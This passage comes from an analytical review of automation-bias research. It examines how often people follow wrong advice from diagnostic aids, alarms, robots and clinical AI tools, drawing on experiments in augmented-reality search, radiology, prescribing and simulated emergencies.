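The AutoCAMS aid gave operators a diagnosis. Other cues show people where to look, which draws their attention away from everything else. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested such cues in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*. Psychology students wearing augmented-reality headsets, which overlay graphics on the wearer's view of the room, had to find one of 48 similar objects built from toy blocks.

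Before each search, the headset displayed a picture of the target for five seconds. In some searches, a green arrow then pointed to the target. In others, a small map marked its position, or the picture stayed on display while the student searched. The students also did some searches without any of these aids.

For 28 of the students, each kind of cue was wrong in two of its 12 searches. In those searches the target was not in the room, and the arrow and the map led to a lookalike that differed from it in two respects, such as color and shape. The right response was to select a blue block that meant "object not present". The researchers had told these students that the cues might not be fully reliable.

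Students chose correctly 89 percent of the time when the arrow was right, but 13 percent of the time when it was wrong, or about seven correct responses in 56 chances. The map gave almost the same result. Warden and colleagues put the error rate for these two location cues, when wrong, at about 92 percent, although their figure for the arrow implies 87 percent. Accuracy with the picture fell from 80 percent when it was right to 43 percent when it was wrong.

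The arrow was also the most useful cue when it was right, saving about ten seconds compared with searching unaided. Warden and colleagues conclude that the most effective cue produces the strongest automation bias. They connect this with attentional tunneling, in which a compelling display keeps people's attention away from the world beyond it. In earlier military experiments they cite, soldiers with augmented-reality cues were less likely to detect dangerous targets that the system had not marked.

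The arrow may have done more harm than the picture because it captured attention, because it left students with weaker contrary evidence, or for both reasons. A student who followed the arrow had to compare the lookalike with a memory of a picture seen several seconds earlier. With the picture cue, the true target was still on display, so the student could compare the two directly. The picture was also accurate, although the object it showed was missing.

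Students were right in only about 65 percent of searches without a cue, so some would probably have forgotten the correct object and chosen the wrong one anyway. But memory failure would have to be far more common on these trials to explain an 87 percent error rate, even though the objects were about as hard to tell apart in the other searches.

Students took longer to respond when the cues were wrong. Warden and colleagues infer that the students were not always following blindly, since people who noticed nothing would respond at the usual speed. This seems to conflict with AutoCAMS, where the students who made the error did not slow down. However, the average response time in the search experiment includes both people who followed the cue and people who caught the mistake. Anyone who rejected the lookalike may have searched much of the room before deciding that the target was absent, and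 a few long searches could raise the average even if the followers noticed nothing.

### Where doctors look when AI marks an image

Several recent studies have used eye tracking to test whether radiologists search an image differently when an AI system marks suspicious areas on it. The marks draw the eye, as expected, but their effect on the rest of the search varies.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) compared how radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. Twelve radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them from women with breast cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the areas containing lesions, covered less of the breast overall, and were more accurate. So a narrower search is not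 in itself a sign of harm, and may be a benefit of knowing where to look.

A pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern. Three radiologists each read 180 images with boxes around suspected lesions, then read the same images without boxes at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a lesion, they looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer, and spent 4.9 seconds more on the whole image. Their gaze also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The boxes seem to have prompted a more thorough search, although all three readers saw the images with boxes first, so familiarity may have made the second reading quicker.

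Matsumoto and colleagues analyzed eye movements only for correctly marked lesions, which can't show how someone comes to follow a false mark. But on 12 healthy images with a false box, one radiologist accepted eight of the boxes, while the other two accepted one each. The radiologist who accepted eight was right about only two of the images with the boxes, compared with seven without them.

On the correctly marked images, the same radiologist also read fastest and covered the least of the lungs, typically spending about five seconds on an image while the others spent 13 or more. This is consistent with blinding, but the radiologist read slightly faster without the boxes, so the marks may not have caused the brief searching. It may have been a habit that left this person more exposed to false marks, though one reader is too few to establish that.

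In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast-screening readers interpret 60 mammograms without AI, then the same mammograms with AI six weeks later. The AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked something that was not cancer in another 14.

When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent to 39 percent. These misses are omission errors. Commission errors arise when the AI falsely marks a healthy case, but the readers correctly cleared more of these cases with AI (39 percent) than without it (21 percent).

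The researchers suggest that readers can dismiss false marks, but the scores beside the marks may have helped. The AI scored each suspicious region out of 100 and displayed those that scored at least ten. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows a healthy case from the study in which the AI displayed three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring ten. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, even though the researchers counted the marks as false alarms. A false mark with a high score could have the opposite effect.

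The eye movements changed much less than the diagnoses. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (brief pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Fixations also shortened, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. In their abstract, Taib and colleagues report this change for the false marks, but AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers.

Such small differences seem too small to explain by themselves why the detection rate fell by almost half. The AI may have changed where readers looked more than these figures show, because averages over a whole image can hide a larger change in how long they looked at the cancer itself. Or readers may have looked at the cancer much as before but judged it differently because the AI had not marked it.

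### What clicks, gaze and recall can reveal

AutoCAMS operators had to click to open a reading, so an operator who never opened a necessary reading cannot have taken it in. Such unopened readings are the firmest evidence of blinding that click records can provide. Across the two experiments, 13 of the 29 students who followed a final wrong diagnosis had left at least one necessary reading unopened. These 13 may have seen part of the contrary evidence, but not enough to refute the diagnosis.

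The other 16 are harder to classify. Researchers questioned only the five in the second experiment, so the 11 in the first could have looked at the contrary evidence without taking it in, or noticed it and discounted it. The students who erred kept the same pace, which favors the first explanation, but any one of them could still have noticed the evidence and discounted it.

An opened reading also stays on the screen for ten seconds whether or not the operator looks at it. Having to click makes checking more deliberate than on an ordinary panel, where a glance takes no effort and may be accidental. The researchers had told the students to check every diagnosis, so some may have opened the readings mainly because they were supposed to. That would make looking without seeing more common in the experiment than among operators who choose what to check.

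Eye tracking measures more directly what a person looks at, but attention can move separately from the eyes. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight computer's current mode and still made an error about the mode. People can also notice a large or moving object without looking straight at it. Gaze data can therefore support a claim that someone missed a reading or had a chance to see it, but can't establish that they understood it.

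Eye-tracking equipment also fails to record some of the gaze data. In the chest X-ray study, one of the three radiologists had usable gaze data from both sessions for only 74 of the 96 correctly marked images. If radiologists tend to look away from the screen at particular moments, such as when they are confident, the missing data would not be random.

Of the three measures, only recall tests what the person understood. Someone who reports the contrary evidence correctly probably took it in, as the last student in the second AutoCAMS experiment did. An incorrect report is more ambiguous, since the person may have seen the evidence correctly and then forgotten it. Asking before the decision would leave less time to forget, but an operator who has just been asked about the nitrogen flow is likely to look at it again.

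## Do people notice the contrary evidence and reject it?

People sometimes take in contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway, but few experiments have shown this. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that Parasuraman and Manzey noted in 2010 how little evidence there was on whether commission errors come from weighing sources badly or from neglecting information one has looked at. In a later study using AutoCAMS, one student followed the aid despite being able to report all the contrary evidence. In two earlier studies with a similar life-support simulation, 21 percent and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. According to Manzey and colleagues, only a minority made the error after checking everything they needed.

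People can reject contrary evidence in several ways. A pilot who sees a fire warning and normal gauges may accept that the gauges are probably working but give them too little weight, or may assume the fire has damaged them and disregard their readings. A pilot may also interpret an ambiguous sign, such as a slight vibration, as proof of a fire. Any of these can lead to a needless shutdown, but a pilot who reinterprets the vibration may never sense a conflict. The pilots with phantom memories of a fire could have reinterpreted the evidence in this way, if they looked at the indicators at all.

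Whether people give contrary evidence too little weight depends on how reliable both sources are. Suppose one of two engines has failed, and the computer and the gauges disagree about which. The computer is right 90 percent of the time and the gauges 80 percent. If the engines are equally likely to fail and the two sources err independently, the chance that the computer is right is about 69 percent. A pilot who feels 99 percent sure that the computer is right has given the gauges too little weight, but still shuts down the engine more likely to have failed. An experiment that records only decisions will not detect this misjudgement.

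### Why someone might side with the machine

The usual explanation is that people overestimate how well the machine does the job. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Dzindolet and colleagues asked participants to predict how an automated aid and a human assistant would perform. Most expected the automated aid to do much better. Participants also trusted an aid more after hearing why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. In a 2004 review, Lee and See described people treating automated systems as highly capable, sometimes more capable than themselves or other humans, because the systems had a good reputation or had worked well for them before.

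Someone who believes computers are superior has a reason to discount a gauge or suppose it is broken. But this belief isn't necessary for a commission error, since the students in Skitka's flight task underestimated their aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong recommendations. The belief may matter most when the evidence is in plain view. In early work by Skitka's group, where all the relevant data were easy to see, it strongly predicted whether people followed a recommendation that the data contradicted. In an experiment the group published in 2000, the relationship was fairly weak. The researchers argued that attention and effort matter much more when information is harder to get.

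Deference to authority is a different explanation. People may follow a source's instructions because it seems to be in charge, without judging how often it is right. If so, we would expect them to keep following it after it has made mistakes.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence in favor of what one already believes. An alert usually arrives before the operator has looked at anything else, so the operator's first theory of what is wrong comes from the alert. A colleague's guess could have the same effect, so this explanation doesn't require any special respect for machines. It would explain why someone reads a vibration as a sign of fire, but it applies only when the evidence can be read in more than one way. The AutoCAMS readings left little room for interpretation, although the three misremembered nitrogen flows may be examples of confirmation bias.

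### Three scenarios with nothing to search for

Skitka tested whether people discount contrary evidence they have noticed. Participants read exactly what the gauges showed, so they didn't need to check for themselves. If they still followed the computer, failure to check couldn't be the reason.

In the aircraft scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang, struggling with the controls and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off. The gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students first had to answer questions to show they understood what each source recommended.

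They then made 18 choices between the engines. For each choice, they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were (90, 80 or 50 percent each) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away. Skitka's report gives the top figure as 99 percent in an overview and in one passage of the results, but the methods section and a sample question give 90, which is more likely to be right.

Another 69 students imagined driving home late at night. For half, the car's computer warned that the engine was overheating and urged them to stop, but the gauges were normal. For the others, the gauges showed overheating and the computer found no problem. The neighborhood was sometimes safe and sometimes dangerous. In the last scenario, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor that one source reported was overheating. An emergency shutdown could cut off electricity to thousands of residents for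 hours. Wrongly keeping the reactor running might or might not release radioactivity. This scenario used only the 90 and 80 percent reliabilities.

Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Because the stated reliabilities were balanced, a group with no preference for either source should average zero.

| Scenario | Students | Mean preference | Standard deviation |
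|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

The aircraft result rules out an average preference for the computer of more than about one choice in 18. When one source was more reliable, the great majority of students picked it. Students slightly favored the computer when both sources were equally reliable, but chance could explain the difference.

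Skitka concluded that people who commit these errors fail to check the other sources, rather than checking them and discounting what they show. She found this encouraging because she thought discounting would be very hard to remedy.

### What the scenarios leave open

An average can be near zero even when some people strongly prefer one source, as long as others prefer the opposite one. In the aircraft scenario, students' individual averages clustered around −0.33 and 0.33, which Skitka interpreted as two groups, one inclined toward the gauges and the other toward the computer.

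The clusters at 0.33 and −0.33 need not contain anyone who discounted better evidence. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in six, and the two were equally reliable in six. A student who always followed the more reliable source and settled every tie in favor of the computer would choose the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for a score of 0.33. Settling every tie in favor of the gauges would give −0.33. Other patterns of choice could produce the same totals.

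Personality explained little of the differences. In the aircraft scenario, students who favored the computer were somewhat more closed-minded. In the car scenario they were less tolerant of ambiguity, and in the nuclear scenario they had a stronger preference for order. Each correlation was about 0.26, and no trait showed one in more than one scenario. With around a dozen traits tested each time, chance could easily produce one such result per study.

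A more serious problem is that Skitka told the students how reliable each source was. People might reject a gauge because they overrate the computer, but the instructions corrected that belief before every choice. The students also had no reason to explain the gauges away, since the stated percentage already allowed for faulty ones. And the readings came as plain sentences, so there was nothing ambiguous to reinterpret. The studies therefore tested only whether people favor a computer when they know how often each source is right, which pilots and plant operators seldom do.

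The choices were also hypothetical, and the 18 questions were nearly identical except for the percentages, which encourages people to compare the percentages. People who compare them correctly on a questionnaire may not do so in a real emergency, such as smoke in the cockpit.

Still, the comparison with the flight task favors Skitka's interpretation. Students in the flight task also knew that their gauges were more reliable than the aid, yet they usually followed its wrong recommendations. One large difference is that they had to look at the gauges while steering, whereas the students in the scenarios had the readings in front of them.

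### A preference for doing something

In the car and nuclear scenarios, students favored a particular action rather than the computer. In the nuclear scenario, they chose to shut down the reactor about 68 percent of the time when the computer recommended it (average score 0.36) and 69 percent when the gauges indicated it (average score −0.38). The overall average was close to zero because the two groups' scores canceled out.

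The preference for action was stronger when an overheated reactor could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students tended to stop the car in a safe neighborhood, whichever source reported the problem, but not in a dangerous one. The preference for action affected their choices in eight of the nine combinations of reliability. The exception was when an unreliable computer disagreed with highly reliable gauges. Students then sided with the gauges about equally in both conditions.

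Skitka calls this an action bias and regards it as less rational than following the more reliable source. But following the more reliable source is the best rule only when both mistakes are equally harmful. Suppose the computer, which is right 80 percent of the time, reports that the reactor is overheating, and the gauges, which are right 90 percent of the time, show that it isn't. If the two err independently and the chance of overheating was 50 percent beforehand, it is still 31 percent after both readings. Most people would accept a few hours without electricity to avoid that risk.

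The chance would be far smaller if overheating were rare, as it is in real reactors. Skitka didn't tell the students how common overheating was, so it is hard to say how many of their shutdowns were mistakes. Stopping a car in a safe neighborhood is even easier to defend, since it does little harm and may save the engine.

A preference for action could account for some of the errors in the earlier experiments. Skitka's flight-task aid always recommended an action, while the gauges usually indicated a different action or none. The false fire message likewise called for a shutdown when the indicators gave no reason for one. Those experiments therefore can't separate the effect of trust in the machine from that of a wish to act.

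A desire to act can't explain all commission errors. In the electronic checklist experiment, the crews were choosing which engine to shut down. In AutoCAMS, there was a real fault, and the students had to order one repair or another. The pilots in the icing simulator also had to choose between two recoveries. People who wanted to act could have done so by following the contrary evidence.

### Contradicting an alarm takes more certainty than obeying it

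An operator who obeys an alarm that is right 90 percent of the time has a 10 percent risk of error. The risk is the same for an operator who ignores an alarm that is right only 10 percent of the time. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) compared how people handle these two situations in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*.

In one experiment, 80 students ran a simulated chemical plant. A monitoring system used a red light to indicate a faulty container of product and a green light to indicate a good one. The students could rework the container, let it pass, or check it first by opening an image that was always accurate. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their other job of calculating and ordering chemical supplies. The researchers divided the students into five groups, whose alarms were right 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the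 time.

Students with the 90 percent alarm most often obeyed it without checking. Those with the 10 percent alarm checked nearly every time and hardly ever ignored it outright. Yet they gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, so needless rework lost them as many points as a missed fault. The pattern was much the same in a further experiment with 60 students, in which a check took about 14 seconds.

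Under the experiment's scoring, the students with the reliable alarm were right not to check, so their choice doesn't show carelessness. A check removed a 10 percent risk of losing two points instead of gaining two, which made it worth 0.4 points. In the eight seconds a check took, students could earn a little over one point by completing chemical orders, based on their rate in a version without checks. The students with the unreliable alarm departed from the best strategy because they were too cautious about contradicting it.

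Obeying a red light also means acting, so a preference for action might explain part of this. Responses to green lights help separate that preference from obedience. In the group with the 90 percent alarm, most containers were faulty and a green light was correct only 41 percent of the time, so reworking every container with a green light would have been right more often than wrong. Almost everyone instead let these containers pass or checked them first, which looks more like reluctance to contradict the system than eagerness to act. When checks took longer, two of the 12 students in the corresponding group did start reworking nearly all the containers with green lights.

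The students who checked an alarm also generally used what they found. In the group where only 10 percent of alarms were true, students made the right decision on 98 percent of all alarms, so they can hardly have been dismissing the images. But people have little reason to trust an alarm that is usually wrong, so this doesn't show what they would do if an image contradicted a system they trusted.

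Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, repeated the comparison with a low-risk task and a neutrally named "assistant system". Participants whose system was right 10 percent of the time again put much effort into checking it, while those whose system was right 90 percent of the time did not. Günzler and Manzey conclude that people have a general commission bias that doesn't depend on danger or the word "alarm".

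In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), raising the risk made people check more with every alarm system tested, especially those prone to false alarms. The asymmetry may therefore exist without danger but still change in size with it.

These experiments are only indirectly relevant to whether people reject contrary evidence. The check in the chemical plant gave a definite answer, whereas a shadow on a scan or a shudder in the controls usually leaves some doubt. Someone who needs more certainty to contradict a machine than to follow it could notice such evidence, find it fairly convincing and still follow the machine. They would be giving the evidence too little weight without believing anything false about it.

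### Following a robot past the exit sign

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known demonstration of deference to a machine, which used a mock building fire. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

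While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it lose its way minutes earlier. Robinette had expected some people to trust the robot, but not all of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*.

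The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. In their earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This fits the idea that a robot can keep its authority after making mistakes, even though the mistakes should have weakened people's belief in its ability.

Following the robot was less clearly a commission error. The back exit was a real way out, and an unfamiliar exit can be the better one. Georgia Tech's researchers wanted rescue robots partly because people sometimes ignore nearby emergency exits and head for the entrance they know. If a robot gets lost on the way to a conference room, people have reason to doubt its directions, but only weak evidence that a particular exit is unsafe.

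In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed toward a dark room visibly blocked by furniture. The cue was plainly wrong, and the volunteers questioned the robot, but some still followed its instructions.

The experiment didn't test the same directions from a human guide or an illuminated arrow, so it can't show that a robot has more authority than either. The volunteers had also just followed this robot at the experimenters' request, and some may have assumed that they were supposed to keep following it, or guessed that the smoke was harmless. The robot may also have kept people from noticing the exit signs at all, in which case they didn't reject that evidence.

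A machine can also give people reasons to set other evidence aside. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people evacuated a simulated building in which an animated crowd moved one way and a robot pointed another. They were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. The crowd was visible throughout, so the explanation probably changed how much weight people gave to the crowd's direction. However, a crowd is a poor guide to the nearest exit, so people may be right to ignore it.

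### When people have already judged for themselves

To show that someone rejected evidence, researchers need to know how that person interpreted it before the machine gave its advice. A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, comes closer to meeting this requirement than the robot study. Participants played six rounds of a game in which they decided whether to cooperate with another player. They saw that player's earlier choices and judged whether the player would cooperate in return. In the fourth round, some also received advice labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert before they decided.

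Among participants who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6 percent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 percent when an AI advised them to cooperate. These people had looked at the record and drawn an unfavorable conclusion, so failing to notice the evidence can't easily explain why so many acted against that conclusion. Most of those who received the advice still followed their own judgement.

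Advice from the human expert had no statistically significant effect. This suggests the AI label made the advice more influential, but a significant result for AI advice and a nonsignificant one for human advice don't by themselves show that the effects differ. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants changed their minds about the other player or followed the advice while still expecting a refusal.

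The participants weren't clearly wrong to follow the AI, either. A few past choices are weak evidence of what a stranger will do next, and the participants couldn't tell how good the AI's predictions were. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the result as strong support for strong automation bias. It is good evidence that people will set aside a judgement they have already made, but the game had no instrument reading or later test result to prove that the judgement deserved more weight. Studies of negative consultations are stronger in this respect, because the researchers know the right diagnosis and can tell when an expert had reached it before seeing the machine's advice.

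## How often does wrong advice overturn a clinician's correct judgement?

Two experiments recorded clinicians' judgements with and without a machine's advice. Clinicians replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in about 5 percent of all cases in one experiment and about 7 percent in the other. In most cases they could not have made this mistake, because the machine was right or their own answer was already wrong. When family doctors had been right and the machine was wrong, they seem to have switched to a wrong answer about a third of the time.

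### Two ways to measure the effect

In one common design, clinicians judge cases with correct advice, wrong advice or no advice, and researchers compare the results. If doctors get 80 percent of cases right without advice and 50 percent with wrong advice, the wrong advice has lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. But the comparison can't show whether a particular doctor had reached the right answer and then changed it because of the advice. Some may have read the advice first and never formed a judgement of their own.

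In the other design, clinicians answer before they see the advice, so researchers can count negative consultations. This order also makes blinding less likely, because doctors have to look at the evidence before they see the advice. The measured rate may therefore be lower than the rate in a clinic where the alert appears before the doctor has looked at anything.

Even a negative consultation doesn't establish information rejection bias. The doctor may have first reached the right answer by guessing, with little understanding to set aside. Or the advice may have prompted the doctor to look at the image again and mistake a harmless shadow for a tumor.

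*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* illustrates why changed answers are hard to interpret. Radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images, and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI system's output. A count of changed ratings would combine residents who looked again with residents who deferred to the AI. Their reasons for changing a category were split fairly evenly between the AI highlighting a finding they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

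### Family doctors who answered first

In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) gave 26 British general practitioners 20 simulated prescribing scenarios each. The doctors chose a prescription, saw computer advice that was right 70 percent of the time, and could then change their choice. Their accuracy rose from 50.4 to 58.3 percent. The advice led them to correct a mistake in 13.1 percent of the 520 cases and to replace a correct answer with a wrong one in 5.2 percent, or about 27 cases.

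That 5.2 percent understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because only 156 cases came with wrong advice. If the doctors' first answers were right in about half of these cases, as they were overall, they started with about 79 correct judgements and overturned about 34 percent of them.

The same arithmetic suggests that correct advice led the doctors to fix about 38 percent of their wrong first answers. So they accepted good advice hardly more often than bad advice, and apparently had trouble telling the two apart. The aid still helped them overall because it was right more often than they were.

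These estimates rest on few events, which made the rate of automation bias hard for Goddard to analyze. Doctors' trust in the specific aid, their confidence in the decision and the difficulty of the scenario influenced how often they switched their answers. Their general trust in decision aids had no significant effect.

### Pathologists and a suggested number

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can give a false negative if too few of the cells in a sample come from the tumor. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

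The experts first estimated alone. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector, so its errors were real rather than invented by the researchers. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an expert's estimate of the share of tumor cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent, the minimum required for direct DNA sequencing, as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, experts moved from their original side of this threshold to the AI's side. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgement in 38, so these negative consultations made up about 7 percent of all estimates made with AI.

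The experts' average error still fell with AI, from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. The AI seems to have improved the typical estimate but done slightly more harm than good at the one threshold that mattered, although the 38 to 29 split could easily be due to chance.

Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review found rates of 6 to 11 percent in other medical specialties, and they take the agreement as a sign that the bias is robust. But the rate depends on how often the machine errs and how often clinicians are right on their own, as well as on how readily clinicians yield to wrong advice. Two studies can therefore both find a rate of 7 percent even if the clinicians in one yield much more readily than those in the other.

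The pathology study also measured anchoring, the tendency of a person's estimate to move toward a suggested number. Suppose the true figure is 60 percent, a pathologist first estimates 55, the AI predicts 35, and the pathologist settles on 45. The estimate has moved halfway toward a wrong number, but it is still above the 25 percent line, so this isn't a negative consultation. If the true figure were 35, the first estimate 30, the AI's prediction 10 and the final estimate 20, the shift would also be ten points, but it would count as a negative consultation because the estimate fell below the line.

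The researchers modeled the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × AI prediction

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the expert adopted its prediction. When Rosbach and colleagues fitted separate weights to the data, they got 0.44 for the AI and 0.55 for the expert's first estimate. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

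A weight near one half isn't necessarily a bias, because averaging two estimates is sensible when they are equally good and their errors are independent. Anchoring leads to a commission error only when the expert could have recognized that the AI's number was wrong and moved toward it anyway.

There is also some doubt about how much the AI influenced the experts. Estimates by eye vary from one occasion to the next, and no group estimated the images twice without AI. Rosbach and colleagues calculated a reliance score that runs from 0, for an expert who kept the first estimate, to 1, for one who adopted the AI's number. The average was 0.51, but experts who ignored the AI and estimated again would still average 0.5 if their first estimates and the AI's predictions were equally accurate and had unrelated errors, because each new estimate would be as likely to fall near one as the other.

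The AI was about as accurate as the experts, with the better estimate in 297 comparisons and the worse one in 234. An expert's habits probably shape both of their estimates and keep them closer together than chance would, so the AI very likely had some effect. Still, some of the 38 negative consultations may be ordinary variation in estimates near the 25 percent line. Goddard's design avoids most of this problem because the doctors saw the advice during the same scenario instead of two weeks later.

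### False alerts about safe medicines

Prescribing software usually gives its advice as an alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees entered prescriptions for nine simulated patients. Each patient had a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for them. For some patients the software gave no alert, for some it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, and for the rest it flagged a safe one instead. The students could check a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them to trust it over the alerts.

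Students made the commission error of withholding a safe medicine in 64.3 percent of scenarios where it triggered a false alert, compared with 7.4 percent of scenarios without alerts. Wrong support also raised total prescribing errors by 86.6 percent compared with no support, from 320 to 597, but that total includes omission errors, in which students failed to catch dangerous medicines, and ordinary copying slips.

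This is a large effect, but many of the students may not have formed a judgement for the alert to overturn. They were working through a list that someone else had drawn up, and the alert appeared once they had entered the medicine. The software also made it easier to follow an alert than to override it, since a student had to give a reason for overriding it but not for removing the medicine.

The computer log of the students' drug reference use provides some evidence about how they went wrong. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), students who did not open the page about the flagged medicine were more likely to accept the false alert, which is what blinding would produce. Students also spent a smaller share of their time on the reference when they had alerts (18.2 percent with correct alerts and 26.6 percent with wrong ones) than when they had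 no support (34 percent).

However, 45.9 percent of those who opened the relevant page still withheld the medicine, even though the page contradicted the alert. They may have missed the information, or they may have read that the medicine was safe and decided not to take the risk. When the alerts were wrong, students who made a commission error spent 23.6 percent of their time on references, compared with 29.7 percent for those who made no error. This suggests shallow reading, but the students chose how much to read, and the more careful ones may also have known more about the medicines.

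PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital case that is easier to classify. A pharmacy employee had accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the ordering system after confusing it with Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. A nurse noticed that the display on the automated dispensing cabinet didn't match a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but trusted the display. The nurse had seen the conflict, so failure to look can't explain this error.

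### Suggestions and marks on mammograms

The largest effects come from an experiment with mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the size of each group.

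| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist got only two or three of the 12 misleading cases right. A BI-RADS category helps doctors decide what to do next, though it is not itself a diagnosis. Following a wrong suggestion is therefore a commission error whether the category is too low, which falsely reassures the radiologist, or too high, which can lead to needless tests.

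The drop of 60 points compares accuracy under wrong advice with accuracy under correct advice, and no group worked without advice, so it does not mean that wrong advice overturned 60 percent of correct judgements. Correct suggestions probably raised accuracy above the radiologists' unaided level, so the drop combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Some radiologists would also have chosen the wrong category unaided.

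Advice that doesn't give the answer seems to mislead clinicians less. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which residents saw an estimate of how likely a breast finding was to be cancer. They chose the right management in 84.0 percent of cases when the estimate was correct and 67.3 percent when it was deliberately wrong. They chose the right BI-RADS category in 72.7 and 62.0 percent of cases, a difference that chance could explain. A resident told that the risk is intermediate still has to choose a category and a management plan, whereas Dratsch's radiologists could copy the category they were given. This may explain the smaller effect, but the cases and readers also differed between the studies.

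Marks on an image are even weaker advice. The British screening readers studied by Taib and colleagues correctly cleared more healthy cases with the AI's false marks than without them. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), an older study, also found no commission effect from false prompts. In that study, 20 readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with CAD prompts, and 19 others examined the same sets without them. The readers with prompts detected fewer cancers, mainly because they missed those that the software had failed to mark, which is an omission effect.

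The same group found a weak commission effect in *CAD in mammography* (2008), where they analyzed how readers judged individual lesions instead of only whether they recalled the patient for more tests. Recall decisions can hide commission errors, because recalling a patient who needs more tests looks correct even if the reader did it because of a false mark. Averages over all readers and cases can also hide effects, as Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) recognized in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, which treats prompts as helping some decisions and hindering others.

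Unlike the experiments above, one described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) compared wrong advice attributed to an AI with the same advice attributed to a human expert. Both reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent. If this finding holds, part of what researchers call automation bias is a more general difficulty with advice from any source that seems competent.

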